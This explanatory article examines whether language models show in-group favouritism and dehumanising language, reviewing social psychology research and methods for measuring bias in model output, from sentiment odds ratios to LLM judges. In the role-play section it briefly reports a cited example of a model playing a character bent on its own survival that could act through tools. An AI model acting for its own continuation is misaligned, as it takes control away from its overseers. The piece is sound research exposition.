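# Do language models reproduce human intergroup bias and dehumanising language in role-play?

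## What do intergroup bias, dehumanisation and role-play mean here?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text and produces new text by predicting what comes next. Users can tell a model to speak as a particular kind of person, and researchers can run many copies of it as the inhabitants of a simulated society. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and researchers are increasingly studying whether a model playing a group member does the same. They take most of their terms from social psychology. The in-group is the group a speaker or agent belongs to, and an out-group is a group it does not belong to. Intergroup bias means treating or describing the in-group better than the out-group.

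### Minimal groups and social identity

Until about 1970, the leading theories attributed intergroup bias either to personality or to real conflicts over resources. The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know whether people would discriminate without either cause. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reports experiments in which Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15 guessed the number of dots on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky.

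The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he was in, supposedly based on his answers but really at random. The boys did not meet as groups, and none knew who else was in his own. A group like this, with an arbitrary label and no history or shared interest, is called a minimal group.

Each boy next divided money between two others, whom he knew only by a code number and a group label. He could never award money to himself. For each decision, he picked one pair of amounts from a row of pairs, called a matrix. Brown reproduces two of these matrices in the textbook *Prejudice*. In the first, the pairs run from 18/5 to 5/18, with the Klee member's amount first, and each pair adds up to 23. A boy trying to be fair would choose 12/11 or 11/12. On average, members of the Klee group chose between 14/9 and 13/10, favouring their own group.

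In the second matrix, the most profitable choice for a boy's own group gives the other group even more. The pairs run from 25 points for the Klee member and 19 for the Kandinsky member, through 13 each, to 1 and 7. A Kandinsky boy who wanted the most money for his fellow member would choose the first pair, which also pays the largest total. But the Kandinsky group's average choice lay between 13 each and a pair giving their own member 12 and the other 11, so their own member lost six or seven points. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, conclude from results like this that people care more about beating the other group than about profit for their own. Fairness probably explains a good part of this result, since the average is close to the equal split, and Tajfel and Turner themselves count fairness as an influential strategy.

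Tajfel and Turner dispute the objection that participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. They say that, in reports after the sessions, only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and those few did not always act on it. They add that the objection doesn't explain why a bare hint about groups should suggest competition when it could as easily suggest sharing. The objection is harder to dismiss for a language model, because its training text probably includes descriptions of these experiments.

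The minimal group effect has replicated well. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) describes a 2025 study that found in-group favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its size varied between societies. An earlier comparison found more favouritism in the United States than in Japan. Because of this variation, and because most of the older samples consisted of white, middle-class students in rich countries, there is no single human figure for a model to match.

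Tajfel and Turner's explanation, social identity theory, assumes that people want to think well of themselves. Their self-image comes partly from the groups they belong to, and they judge those groups by comparing them with others, so they look for comparisons that favour their own group. In the minimal experiment, money is the only available basis for comparison, so they use it. The theory predicts this behaviour only when people see the group as part of who they are, the situation allows a comparison that matters, and the out-group seems worth comparing with.

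Recent experiments challenge the idea that discrimination requires group identity. Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey ran seven experiments with more than 1,400 people in Britain, which the University of Sydney summarised in *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025). Participants chose a painting, estimated the number of dots or tossed a coin, then gave money to one other person after learning only that person's choice or toss. On average, they gave 43.1 per cent more to someone whose result matched their own. A group label may still add to the effect. Tajfel and Turner cite a 1973 experiment in which explicitly random groups produced more discrimination than similarity between individuals did.

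### Favouring one's own and harming others

Intergroup bias consists of in-group favouritism, a more positive attitude toward one's own group, and out-group derogation, a more negative attitude toward the other group. Tajfel's first matrix cannot separate the two, because each point given to one group is taken from the other.

Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues that people often favour their own group without being hostile to others. In a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost all rated themselves above every other group on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness. Yet how highly a group rated itself had essentially no correlation with how much distance it kept from outsiders. Brewer also cites laboratory work in which favouritism almost vanished when participants had to distribute negative outcomes instead of rewards. People seemed reluctant to hurt the other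 group, even though they were willing to give their own group more.

That last finding is less well supported than the first. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues reviewed four decades of experiments and report that few studies confirm the difference between rewards and costs, and that others don't find it. Tajfel and Turner also describe participants who gave less to two out-group members than to two in-group members, even when giving more would have taken nothing from the in-group. A wish to help one's own group does not easily explain this, though withholding a benefit is still milder than inflicting a loss.

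### Threat

Hostility becomes much more likely when one group seems to endanger another. Realistic group conflict theory, which grew out of Muzafer Sherif's studies of competing groups of boys at holiday camps, traces antagonism to rivalry over scarce goods such as wealth or power. A realistic threat is a danger to a group's resources, power or safety. Brewer notes that even an imaginary danger can link loyalty to the in-group with fear of the out-group. For example, researchers found that Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their in-group had more negative attitudes to Afrikaners, but not to English-speaking whites. The researchers interpreted the attitudes to Afrikaners as based on perceived conflict.

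A symbolic threat is a danger to a group's values, beliefs or way of life. Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan's integrated threat theory includes both realistic and symbolic threats. A complaint that newcomers take jobs expresses realistic threat, while a complaint that they will end local customs expresses symbolic threat. Brewer describes a related source of contempt, in which a group comes to treat its own rules as absolute morality and looks down on those who do not follow them. This contempt usually leads to avoidance, and groups have lived with it for long periods without fighting, but the prospect of close contact can turn it into hatred.

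### Dehumanisation and the dispute over it

Dehumanisation means describing or treating people as less than fully human. *Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006) distinguishes two forms. Animalistic dehumanisation denies people the traits that separate humans from other animals, such as refinement, self-control and moral sensibility. Racist comparisons with apes or vermin are familiar examples. Mechanistic dehumanisation likens people to objects or machines by denying them traits that are typical of humans, whether or not animals share them, such as warmth and emotion. Haslam finds this second form in complaints that modern medicine can treat a patient as a body for technicians to process.

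Both forms can occur without open insult. Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues called a subtler tendency to attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to out-groups "infrahumanisation". In their experiments, people attributed more "secondary" emotions, such as hope and remorse, to their own group, but not more "primary" emotions, such as fear and anger, which animals share. This was true of unpleasant secondary emotions as well as pleasant ones, so Haslam distinguishes infrahumanisation from favouritism.

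Nour Kteily and colleagues measured blatant dehumanisation in 2015. They showed people the "ascent of man", a row of silhouettes leading from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human, and asked them to place groups along it from 0 to 100. American respondents placed Arabs and Muslims below Americans. Those who placed a group lower tended to support more aggressive policies towards it, even after the researchers accounted for how much respondents disliked the group.

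Critics doubt that findings of subtle dehumanisation concern humanness. Guilt and remorse feel bad, but people think well of those who show them. An experiment that compares remorse, as a uniquely human emotion, with anger, as one shared with animals, therefore also compares a kind emotion with an unkind one. In *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (2021), Enock and colleagues added uniquely human emotions that people don't admire, such as arrogance and contempt. Participants readily attributed these to out-groups. They attributed kind emotions to their own group and unkind ones to the other group, whether or not animals share those emotions.

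*To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues, 2025) then measured how common the problem is. The researchers had 600 people rate 250 emotion terms, each person on one of three scales: how uniquely human the emotion is, how pleasant it feels, and how kind someone who often feels it is likely to be. They applied the ratings to 152 earlier studies. In 79.6 per cent of these, the uniquely human emotions were also the ones associated with kinder people. In the ten most cited papers, the figure was 95.5 per cent.

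In defence of the concept, Jeroen Vaes maintains that many more studies than the critics acknowledge have found dehumanisation over and above prejudice. Haslam cites research on Israeli attitudes to an ultra-Orthodox out-group, in which dehumanising perceptions helped explain support for aggression but in-group favouritism was unrelated to it. Bunce and colleagues do not claim to have refuted infrahumanisation, and their review left out studies of traits and of animal words. The objection most weakens evidence from lists of emotions. Open comparisons with vermin are a different kind of evidence, although a speaker may use them to express hatred without literally believing them.

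Dehumanisation is also hard to distinguish from dislike in text. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, look for four signs of dehumanisation: negative evaluation of a group, denial of its agency, moral disgust and vermin metaphors. Negative evaluation is also a sign of plain dislike, so a model that writes harshly about an out-group has shown intergroup bias, but not dehumanisation unless at least one of the other three signs is present.

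### How models come to speak as someone

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters θ, to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

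Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. The loss is small when the model gave that token a high probability. The formula has no term for whether the text is decent, so the model does well by predicting more xenophobia after the opening of a xenophobic pamphlet, just as it does by continuing a rebuttal. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

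An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. They typically show it examples of good answers, then have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. The result is usually a polite assistant that declines some requests. This training changes what the model writes by default, but the model can still use what it learned about how prejudiced people talk, which it also needs to write a convincing villain or recognise abuse.

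A persona prompt instructs a model to speak as someone, such as a supporter of a certain party. The prompt becomes part of the text that the model continues, and makes the model more likely to produce what such a speaker might write, without changing its parameters. The model learned to portray that speaker from training text that includes writing about the group by its opponents as well as writing by its members.

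A simulated agent is a language model that a program runs over many turns, with an identity, a memory and a set of possible actions. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents a version of Tajfel's task and describes their usual parts. A profile fixes who the agent is, a memory stores what has happened to it, and a reasoning step combines both with the present situation to reach a decision. The agent then writes its observations and reflections back into memory, where they can influence later turns. Because agents have memory, researchers can separate two sources of bias. The label effect is the favouritism an agent shows when it knows only the group labels. The history effect is the favouritism added when it has also seen how the groups behaved.

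### Holding an attitude and playing a part

When a person says something contemptuous about an out-group, listeners usually infer that the speaker holds that attitude. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that this inference is unsafe for a model, which is better thought of as playing a character. The paper illustrates this with twenty questions. A human player settles on an object before answering. A model can answer consistently without settling on one, and if someone reruns the last step, it can name a different object that fits its earlier answers. On the paper's view, a model similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one.

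A model can produce text that a prejudiced speaker would produce without holding a prejudiced attitude, even in the modest sense of a stable tendency to treat some group worse across tasks, wordings and roles. A bigoted monologue from a model playing a bigot is evidence only that it produces such text, since an actor could deliver the same monologue. Similarly, social identity theory explains the choices of the boys in Tajfel's experiments by their wish to think well of themselves, but a model could reproduce those choices from descriptions of such behaviour without having anything like that wish.

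The line between role-play and attitude is not perfectly sharp. On this view, the helpful assistant is also a character, so a model with no persona prompt is still playing someone, and a bias that turns up reliably in that default character comes close to an attitude in the modest sense. Role-play can also do real damage. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model playing a character that is bent on its own survival. If the model can send messages or use other tools, its actions have real consequences even though it has no real wish to survive. Similarly, an agent that plays a hostile neighbour and controls the distribution of money can leave someone with less money.

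## How are prejudice and dehumanisation measured in generated text?

Tajfel's experimenters could measure favouritism by counting the money each boy gave away. A language model mostly produces sentences, which researchers must turn into numbers before comparing the model with people or with another model. Some classify the text's sentiment or estimate how rude it is, and others ask a second model to rate it. To study dehumanisation, researchers look at which words occur near a group's name or have people label passages. The choice of measure matters because the same sentence can count as friendly on one and dehumanising on another.

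### Sentiment and the odds ratio

In the simplest test, a model finishes a sentence from its opening words. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each of 77 models. They discarded very short sentences and those that shared five consecutive words with another, which removed 40 to 70 per cent of the output. A sentiment classifier, a smaller model trained partly on Twitter posts, then labelled each remaining sentence positive, neutral or negative.

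To compare the two kinds of sentence, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other quantities. For in-group favouritism, the outcome is whether a sentence is positive:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{We} + \beta_2\,\text{variety} + \beta_3\,\text{length}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the sentence is positive, $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, and "We" equals 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. Variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, is the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive divided by the odds for a "They are" sentence of the same length and variety. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A second regression measures out-group derogation as the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative divided by the odds for a "We are"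 sentence of the same length and variety.

The pooled odds ratio for favouritism was 1.93, meaning that the odds of being positive were 93 per cent higher for "We are" sentences than for "They are" sentences. Hu and colleagues describe "We are" sentences as 93 per cent more likely to be positive, but the rise in probability is smaller and depends on how many "They are" sentences are positive. If 25 per cent of a model's "They are" sentences are positive, the odds are 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of 0.64 for "We are" sentences, which is a probability of 0.64/1.64, or about 39 per cent. The probability has therefore risen by 57 per cent. If 60 per cent of the "They are" sentences were positive, the same odds ratio would give 74 per cent for "We are" sentences, a rise of less than a quarter.

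The ratio also doesn't show how common negative sentences are. If 2 per cent of "They are" sentences and 1 per cent of "We are" sentences are negative, the odds ratio is about 2, even though 98 per cent of the "They are" sentences are not negative. Each ratio compares "us" with "them" without a neutral baseline, so a model that writes fewer negative sentences about "us" will score higher on derogation even if its sentences about "them" stay the same.

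More basically, sentiment is only loosely related to attitude. The classifier in the study labelled an apology for inconvenience as negative. Random errors would cancel out over 2,000 sentences, but apologies usually begin with "we", so mislabelling them systematically makes the in-group look worse. "They" may not refer to an out-group either. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the same kind of task, and "they" were running late for a meeting or growing tomatoes. Hu and colleagues got broadly similar results with ten other ways of classifying sentiment, so the choice of classifier probably matters little. They also warn that their method describes a model as a whole and should not be used to classify individual sentences.

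Many chat models produce nearly the same sentence every time when they see only "We are". The researchers therefore gave these models a random sentence from the web first, then asked for a new sentence with the required opening. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, switching to the second prompt lowered both biases in one and raised both in another, so some of the apparent difference between base models and chat models may come from the prompt.

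### Toxicity scores and refusals

A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how rude or hateful a text is. In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) scored more than half a million texts that ChatGPT wrote in March 2023. They used Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. In one part of the study, they gave the model a persona, asked it to talk about a subject such as a country, religion or profession, and collected five answers for each combination of persona and subject.

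ChatGPT sometimes refused, so the researchers also calculated the probability of responding, which is the share of answers that are not refusals. Their program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", or if it contained the words "language model". They checked 200 answers by hand and found that this method worked. If a newer model declined by changing the subject, the program would count that as a response.

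The toxicity score covers only the answers that the model gave, so readers also need the probability that it responded. When the researchers asked for something "toxic" about a subject instead of something "bad", average toxicity rose from 0.28 to 0.32, but the probability of responding fell from 0.75 to 0.55. A neutral request produced a toxicity score of 0.17. Most of the study's results come from requests for negative remarks, so they mainly show what the model writes when asked to be unpleasant.

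Deshpande and colleagues reported the highest of the five scores for each combination. Suppose that five answers score 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.60. Their average is 0.18, but the reported figure is 0.60. Similarly, if one answer in ten scores above 0.5, the chance that at least one of five does so is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

The maximum toxicity score is a sensible guide to what a persistent user could obtain, but it overstates how toxic a typical answer is. It also rises with the number of samples, so it is not comparable with an average or with the maximum of 25 samples. Refusals affect it too, because a persona under which the model answers all five times has more chances to produce a high score than one under which it answers twice. Part of the difference in toxicity between personas may therefore be a difference in how often the model answers.

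Toxicity scores are also a poor guide to whether a text attacks a group. In the study, a complaint about walking, written as a political commentator and full of mild swearing, scored 0.64. An answer written as Genghis Khan, which promised to crush the members of a profession under a horse's hooves, scored only 0.43. A classifier that responds strongly to coarse language will tend to underrate contempt or menace in formal prose, which a model playing a statesman or a scholar is likely to write.

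Perspective's toxicity scores for the same text have changed over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that toxicity figures for old outputs from GPT-2, GPT-3 and other models fell when researchers rescored them with a later version of Perspective. When the researchers also rescored the openings that the models had continued, the figures rose again, especially for toxic openings, probably because fewer openings now counted as toxic and the remaining ones were harsher. A new model can therefore look less toxic than an old one simply because its outputs were scored later.

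The usual remedy is to score both models' outputs on the same day, but researchers will soon be unable to do this with Perspective. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. After that, researchers who want to compare a new model with published figures will need the old texts so they can rescore them with a different classifier.

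### A model as judge

A language model can also rate text according to written instructions. Prama and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score sentences from five models on a scale from 0 (neutral, factual or inclusive) to 100 (strong in-group favouritism or strong hostility to an out-group). The instructions summarise social identity theory and list four things to look for: sorting people into groups, identifying with one of them, comparing it with others, and setting it apart as better.

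In the scored examples, a sentence saying that "they" have different opinions, and that this is fine, gets 10. "They are often misguided but mean no harm" gets 25, and a claim that they are always undermining "our" progress gets 55. Calling them lazy gets 80, calling them subhuman gets 95, and calling for their elimination gets 100. Unlike a sentiment classifier, the judge can detect an accusation made in calm language.

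But the scale combines favouritism, derogation, threat and dehumanisation into one score, so a reader cannot tell from a score of 90 which of them the judge found. Prama and colleagues try to separate the first two by averaging the scores of "We are" sentences as a measure of in-group solidarity and the scores of "They are" sentences as a measure of out-group hostility. This doesn't fully work, because a sentence that begins with "we" can be about the out-group. For example, "We are surrounded by enemies who envy our success" scores 90 and counts as solidarity.

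To test the judge, the researchers had people rate 500 of the sentences under the same instructions. They then calculated the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the human score $h_i$ and the judge's score $m_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |h_i - m_i|$$

GPT-4.1 had an error of 12.6 points as a judge. The errors of four other judges ranged from 14.6 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 27.8 points (DeepSeek 3.1), so the choice of judge can more than double the error.

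Whether GPT-4.1's error of 12.6 points is small depends on how much the sentences' ratings vary. If people had rated every sentence between 50 and 70, a judge that always answered 60 would be wrong by at most 10 points, a smaller error than GPT-4.1's, without distinguishing between any of the sentences. In the main experiment, the judge's scores for sentences of the same kind from the same model usually had a standard deviation of 10 to 14 points. Because the judge's error is about as large as that spread, its ranking of individual sentences is unreliable.

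Averaging over a thousand sentences cancels out much of the judge's error if it errs equally in both directions, but not if it is consistently too strict with "They are" sentences or too lenient with a certain style. The mean absolute error cannot distinguish these cases because it ignores the direction of each mistake. The judge, GPT-4.1, was also one of the five models tested, so it scored its own sentences. The other four models' average out-group scores were within about three points of each other, so a slight preference for one model's style could reorder them.

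### Word lists and word vectors

None of these methods measures dehumanisation specifically. Mendelsohn and colleagues developed a way to measure each of four signs of it, including negative evaluation and vermin metaphors. They used *New York Times* articles about LGBTQ people published from 1986 to 2015, but their method can be applied to any large body of text, including a model's output.

The researchers first measured negative evaluation with a lexicon that gives each of 20,000 words a valence from 0 (most unpleasant) to 1 (most pleasant). A paragraph's score is the average valence of its words. This is crude because a report that A violently attacked B gets a low score, although the writer may well sympathise with B. The researchers added a second lexicon, which lists how a writer who uses a given verb probably regards its subject and object. For "attack", it gives −0.6 for the attacker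 and 0.23 for the victim. This method is more precise, but it covers only 900 verbs and ignores everything in the text except subjects, verbs and objects.

Word lists can reflect the prejudices of the people who rated them. Raters for the valence lexicon gave "gay" 0.388 and "heterosexual" 0.561, so a paragraph would score lower merely for mentioning gay people. Mendelsohn and colleagues removed such terms before calculating the averages. Anyone who applies the lexicon to a model's output would need to do the same.

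One measure of agency uses a list of nearly 2,000 verbs. It is the share of sentences in which the group is the subject of a high-agency verb, such as "searched", which implies acting on a decision in a way that "waited" does not. The measure can go wrong when the rest of the sentence reverses the meaning. "They searched for someone to think for them" contains a high-agency verb, but most readers would take it to mean that the group can't think for itself.

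Moral disgust and vermin metaphors are harder to count, because newspapers rarely call people vermin outright. A writer may only hint at the comparison, for example by choosing "scurry" over "hurry". The researchers looked for such associations with word vectors. A program reads a large body of text and gives every word a list of numbers, its vector, so that words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. To represent the idea of vermin, the researchers averaged the vectors of words such as "rodent", "cockroaches" and "termites", giving frequent words more weight. They built a vector for moral disgust in the same way, from a dictionary of more than 30 words and word stems. They then compared each with the vector of the group's name, using the cosine similarity:

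$$\cos(g,v) = \frac{g \cdot v}{\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the vermin vector is (1, 2) and a group's vector is (3, 1), the top of the fraction is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, the bottom is √10 × √5 ≈ 7.07, and the similarity is 0.71. For a second group with the vector (3, −1), the similarity is 0.14. The first group's name therefore appears in contexts much more like those of vermin words than the second group's name does.

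The use of two words in similar contexts does not show what the writer believes. An article that condemns people for comparing a group to rats also puts the group's name near the word "rats". In the newspaper's text from 2000, the words nearest to the LGBTQ terms included "homophobia" and "discrimination", unpleasant words that probably come from reporting on prejudice rather than from prejudiced writing.

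The method also needs a lot of text, so a researcher studying a language model would have to collect enough of its output to train new vectors. Ready-made vectors would mostly reflect how the group appears in the text they were trained on. Either way, the method gives one number for a whole collection and cannot identify which sentences are dehumanising.

### Human labels and written definitions

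Researchers mostly have people label individual passages according to a definition, then use the labels to train or test a classifier. In *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) labelled 918 passages, about half from film and television subtitles and half from political forums. They broadened the vermin metaphor category to include any harmful comparison with an animal, and added objectification as a fifth category. They counted a passage as dehumanising if it fell into at least one category.

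The two annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they scored about 0.49, or about 0.55 without the passages that either had marked as unsure. Some of the hard cases concerned people who insulted themselves. Others, such as a pun on a politician's name that compared him to slime, required outside knowledge. The annotators also decided that recounting someone else's dehumanising remark does not count as dehumanisation. This matters for role-play because a model may write a story in which one character reports another's abuse.

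The two annotators agreed that a passage was dehumanising in only 55 cases. Of these, 23 contained animal metaphors and 16 contained negative evaluation of a group. One sample sentence for negative evaluation only expresses hatred of a religious group, so more than a quarter of the 55 might not count under a stricter definition.

The best classifier that Engelmann and colleagues tested found 55 per cent of the passages labelled dehumanising (its recall), and about 65 per cent of the passages it flagged had that label (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.59. A simpler method based on keywords and average valence found 75 per cent of the dehumanising passages, but about three-quarters of the passages it flagged were false alarms.

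Newer definitions separate dehumanisation more clearly from other kinds of hostility. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) labelled social media posts for six kinds of rhetoric, including threat, scapegoating, negative evaluation and dehumanisation. They define negative evaluation as contempt that need not portray the target as threatening or less than human, so a post can be hateful without counting as dehumanising. Their definition of dehumanisation is still broad. One of their examples is the claim that immigrants in Springfield were eating people's pets. This claim does not compare anyone to an animal, so a search for words for vermin would miss it.

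Agreement between their two annotators averaged 0.643 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. If two people would agree on half of the items by guessing, a kappa of 0.64 means they agree on 82 per cent. The best of the five language models they tested as classifiers, Qwen3-14B, had an F1 of 0.798 and a kappa of 0.588 against the final labels. All these figures are averages over the six kinds of rhetoric, so the model may be better or worse at recognising dehumanisation in particular.

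The classifier could perform much worse on ordinary text. The researchers built a test set in which 44 per cent of items were positive, because positive posts are rare and a random sample would have contained few. It found 93 per cent of the positive items but also flagged about 31 per cent of the negative ones. If those rates held in a collection where only 5 per cent of posts were positive, about one flagged post in seven would be correct. Ordinary negative posts are probably easier to reject than those in the test, so the real figure may be higher. Even so, anyone who uses such a classifier to count dehumanising sentences in mostly polite model output should check a sample of the flagged sentences by hand.

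Language models can also draft the definitions. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 write two rubrics for hateful rhetoric and prepared a third from an existing human-written manual. One expert on hateful content, who was also a co-author, gave all three the lowest possible mark for clarity, 1 out of 5. This is only one person's opinion, but it suggests that the lack of clarity comes at least as much from the concept as from who writes the rubric. One of o3's rubrics counts comparing a group to an existential threat as dehumanisation, while Gerard and colleagues would label it as threat.

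### Three sentences scored by every measure

The differences are easiest to see in examples. Suppose that a model writes three sentences about the Tarrins, a fictional people to whom the speaker does not belong:

- "They are gentle, loyal creatures who thrive once a good owner has trained them."
- "They are grieving because the flood destroyed their homes."
- "They are dreadful neighbours, and I can't stand them."

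The first sentence is polite but describes the Tarrins as pets. The second is sad and sympathetic. The third is hostile, but it treats the Tarrins as people, since only people can be bad neighbours in this sense. The table shows the results expected from each method's rules and published examples, though a real classifier could give a different result for any of the sentences.

| Measure | Loyal creatures | Flood | Dreadful neighbours |
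|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Toxicity score | Low | Low | Higher |
| Judge model, 0 to 100 | Anywhere from 25 to 95 | Near 0 | About 80 |
| Average valence of words | High | Low | Low |
| Similarity to vermin and disgust words | Low | Low | Low |
| Five-category labels (2024) | Unclear | Not dehumanising | Dehumanising |
| Six-mechanism definitions (2026) | Dehumanising | None of the six | Negative evaluation only |

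In a sentiment test, the sentence about the flood would add to the model's apparent derogation of the Tarrins, and the one about loyal creatures would reduce it. Toxicity scores correctly distinguish the flood sentence from the one about dreadful neighbours, but they would probably rate the one about loyal creatures as harmless. The judge's score for the loyal creatures sentence depends on whether it treats the words as mild condescension, like the "misguided" example at 25, or as a statement that the Tarrins are subhuman, like the example at 95. Word vectors would not help much either, because the vermin list contains rats and cockroaches but no pets. Adding dogs and horses would catch more such comparisons, but also many innocent sentences about people who own animals.

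The two sets of human definitions disagree about both the creatures sentence and the complaint about neighbours. Engelmann and colleagues count an animal metaphor only if the speaker intends harm, and the speaker here may mean to be kind. They also count negative evaluation alone as dehumanising, so the complaint qualifies. Gerard and colleagues ask whether the text denies or diminishes someone's humanity or agency, which the creatures sentence does and the complaint does not. If a model wrote only these two sentences, a study using the 2024 labels and one using the 2026 definitions could both report that half of its output was dehumanising, but each would be counting a different sentence.

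## Do models favour "we" over "they" when given no role?

To measure how a role changes what a model writes about groups, researchers first need to know what it writes without one. In the largest study of this, Hu and colleagues had models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are".

### Base models and chat models

The study pooled results from the 56 models that could continue the bare words "We are" or "They are". Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher for "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115 per cent higher for "They are". The 2024 preprint covers only these 56 models. The version that *Nature Computational Science* published in December 2024 covers 77, but its pooled figures are the same because they also come only from the 56. In the published version, 52 of the 56 showed in-group favouritism and 50 showed out-group derogation.

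In the preprint's raw counts, about 48 per cent of "We are" sentences were positive, compared with 32 per cent of "They are" sentences. About 12 per cent of "We are" sentences were negative, compared with 22 per cent of "They are" sentences, so nearly four in five "They are" sentences were neutral or positive.

Which bias is larger in these counts depends on the scale. Derogation has the higher odds ratio (2.15 against 1.93), but favouritism has the larger gap in percentage points (16 against 10). We therefore can't tell from the study whether models resemble the people Brewer describes, who favour their own group without much hostility to others.

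Comparisons between models have the same problem. Google's base model Gemma-7B had one of the highest odds ratios for derogation, 8.42, while Meta's OPT-30B had only 1.87. Yet Hu and colleagues counted 147 negative sentences among Gemma's thousand about "them", and 359 among OPT's. Gemma's ratio is high because it wrote only 20 negative sentences about "us", while OPT wrote 223. A reader would probably find OPT's output more hostile. Larger models showed no more favouritism than smaller ones of the same family, and only very slightly more derogation.

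Chat models showed less of both biases. Their odds ratios were mostly below 2, and several did not differ significantly from 1, where a value of 1 means no bias. In the preprint, GPT-4 scored 1.04 for favouritism and 1.00 for derogation. The base version of Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 2.12 and 4.67, while the chat version scored 1.11 and 0.72.

Part of that drop may come from the prompt, since the chat models first saw a random sentence from the web. Two families allow a fairer comparison, because the instruction-tuned versions of OPT and BLOOM continued the same bare words as the base versions. When the researchers pooled these with a third family, instruction tuning cut the odds ratio for derogation by about a quarter and left favouritism unchanged. Models also trained on people's preferences between answers scored lower on both, but their prompts differed from those given to the base models.

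GPT-4's balance also depends on the random sentence. When Hu and colleagues asked it only to finish "we are", it wrote that "we" were ready to tackle any challenge or here to assist, and all ten replies they list are upbeat. The random sentence gave the model something else to write about, so its near-perfect balance may mainly show that it follows the context it receives.

### Comparison with human writing

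To estimate a human level of bias, the researchers applied the same procedure to sentences from four large web-text datasets used to train models. In the published version, the odds of a sentence being positive were 68 per cent higher for "We are" than for "They are", and the odds of it being negative were 70 per cent higher for "They are". The preprint gives 68 and 69 per cent.

The collections differ widely around these averages. In the preprint, the odds ratio for favouritism ranges from 1.36 in a web crawl from late 2022 to 1.97 in The Pile, a collection that includes academic papers as well as web pages. For derogation, The Pile has the lowest ratio, 1.43, and the web crawl C4 has the highest, 2.21. A model could therefore match one collection closely and differ greatly from another.

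Hu and colleagues report that 44 of the 56 models did not differ significantly from the human average in favouritism, and 42 did not in derogation. But a test on one model's 2,000 sentences can easily miss a modest difference. In the preprint's pooled comparison of all the models with all the human text, the models show significantly more of both biases. The human odds ratio is about 13 per cent lower for favouritism and 21 per cent lower for derogation.

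The human baseline also measures the text of web pages rather than people's attitudes. Many web sentences that begin "We are" probably come from companies and clubs advertising themselves, and they can praise themselves without thinking badly of others. Since models learn from collections like these, a model that predicts text well should match the baseline closely.

### Who are "they"?

The main objection to the test is that "they" often refers to no out-group, and sometimes not even to people. In text that models wrote without a persona, Prama and colleagues found that the words most closely associated with "they" included "lovely", "gorgeous" and "dancing". If writers mostly use "we" to present themselves and "they" to report on everything else, including problems, the two kinds of sentence will differ in sentiment even if the writers don't dislike outsiders.

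Hu and colleagues tested part of this objection by controlling for subject matter. They used a statistical model to sort sentences from 51 language models into 60 topics, and found that "we" and "they" sentences tended to be about different things. Before they controlled for topic, 48 of the 51 models showed favouritism and 45 showed derogation. When they added topic to the regression, those numbers fell to 44 and 37. Subject matter seems to explain some of the derogation but not most of it. But a topic doesn't identify who "they" are, so this control can't remove every sentence that doesn't refer to a group.

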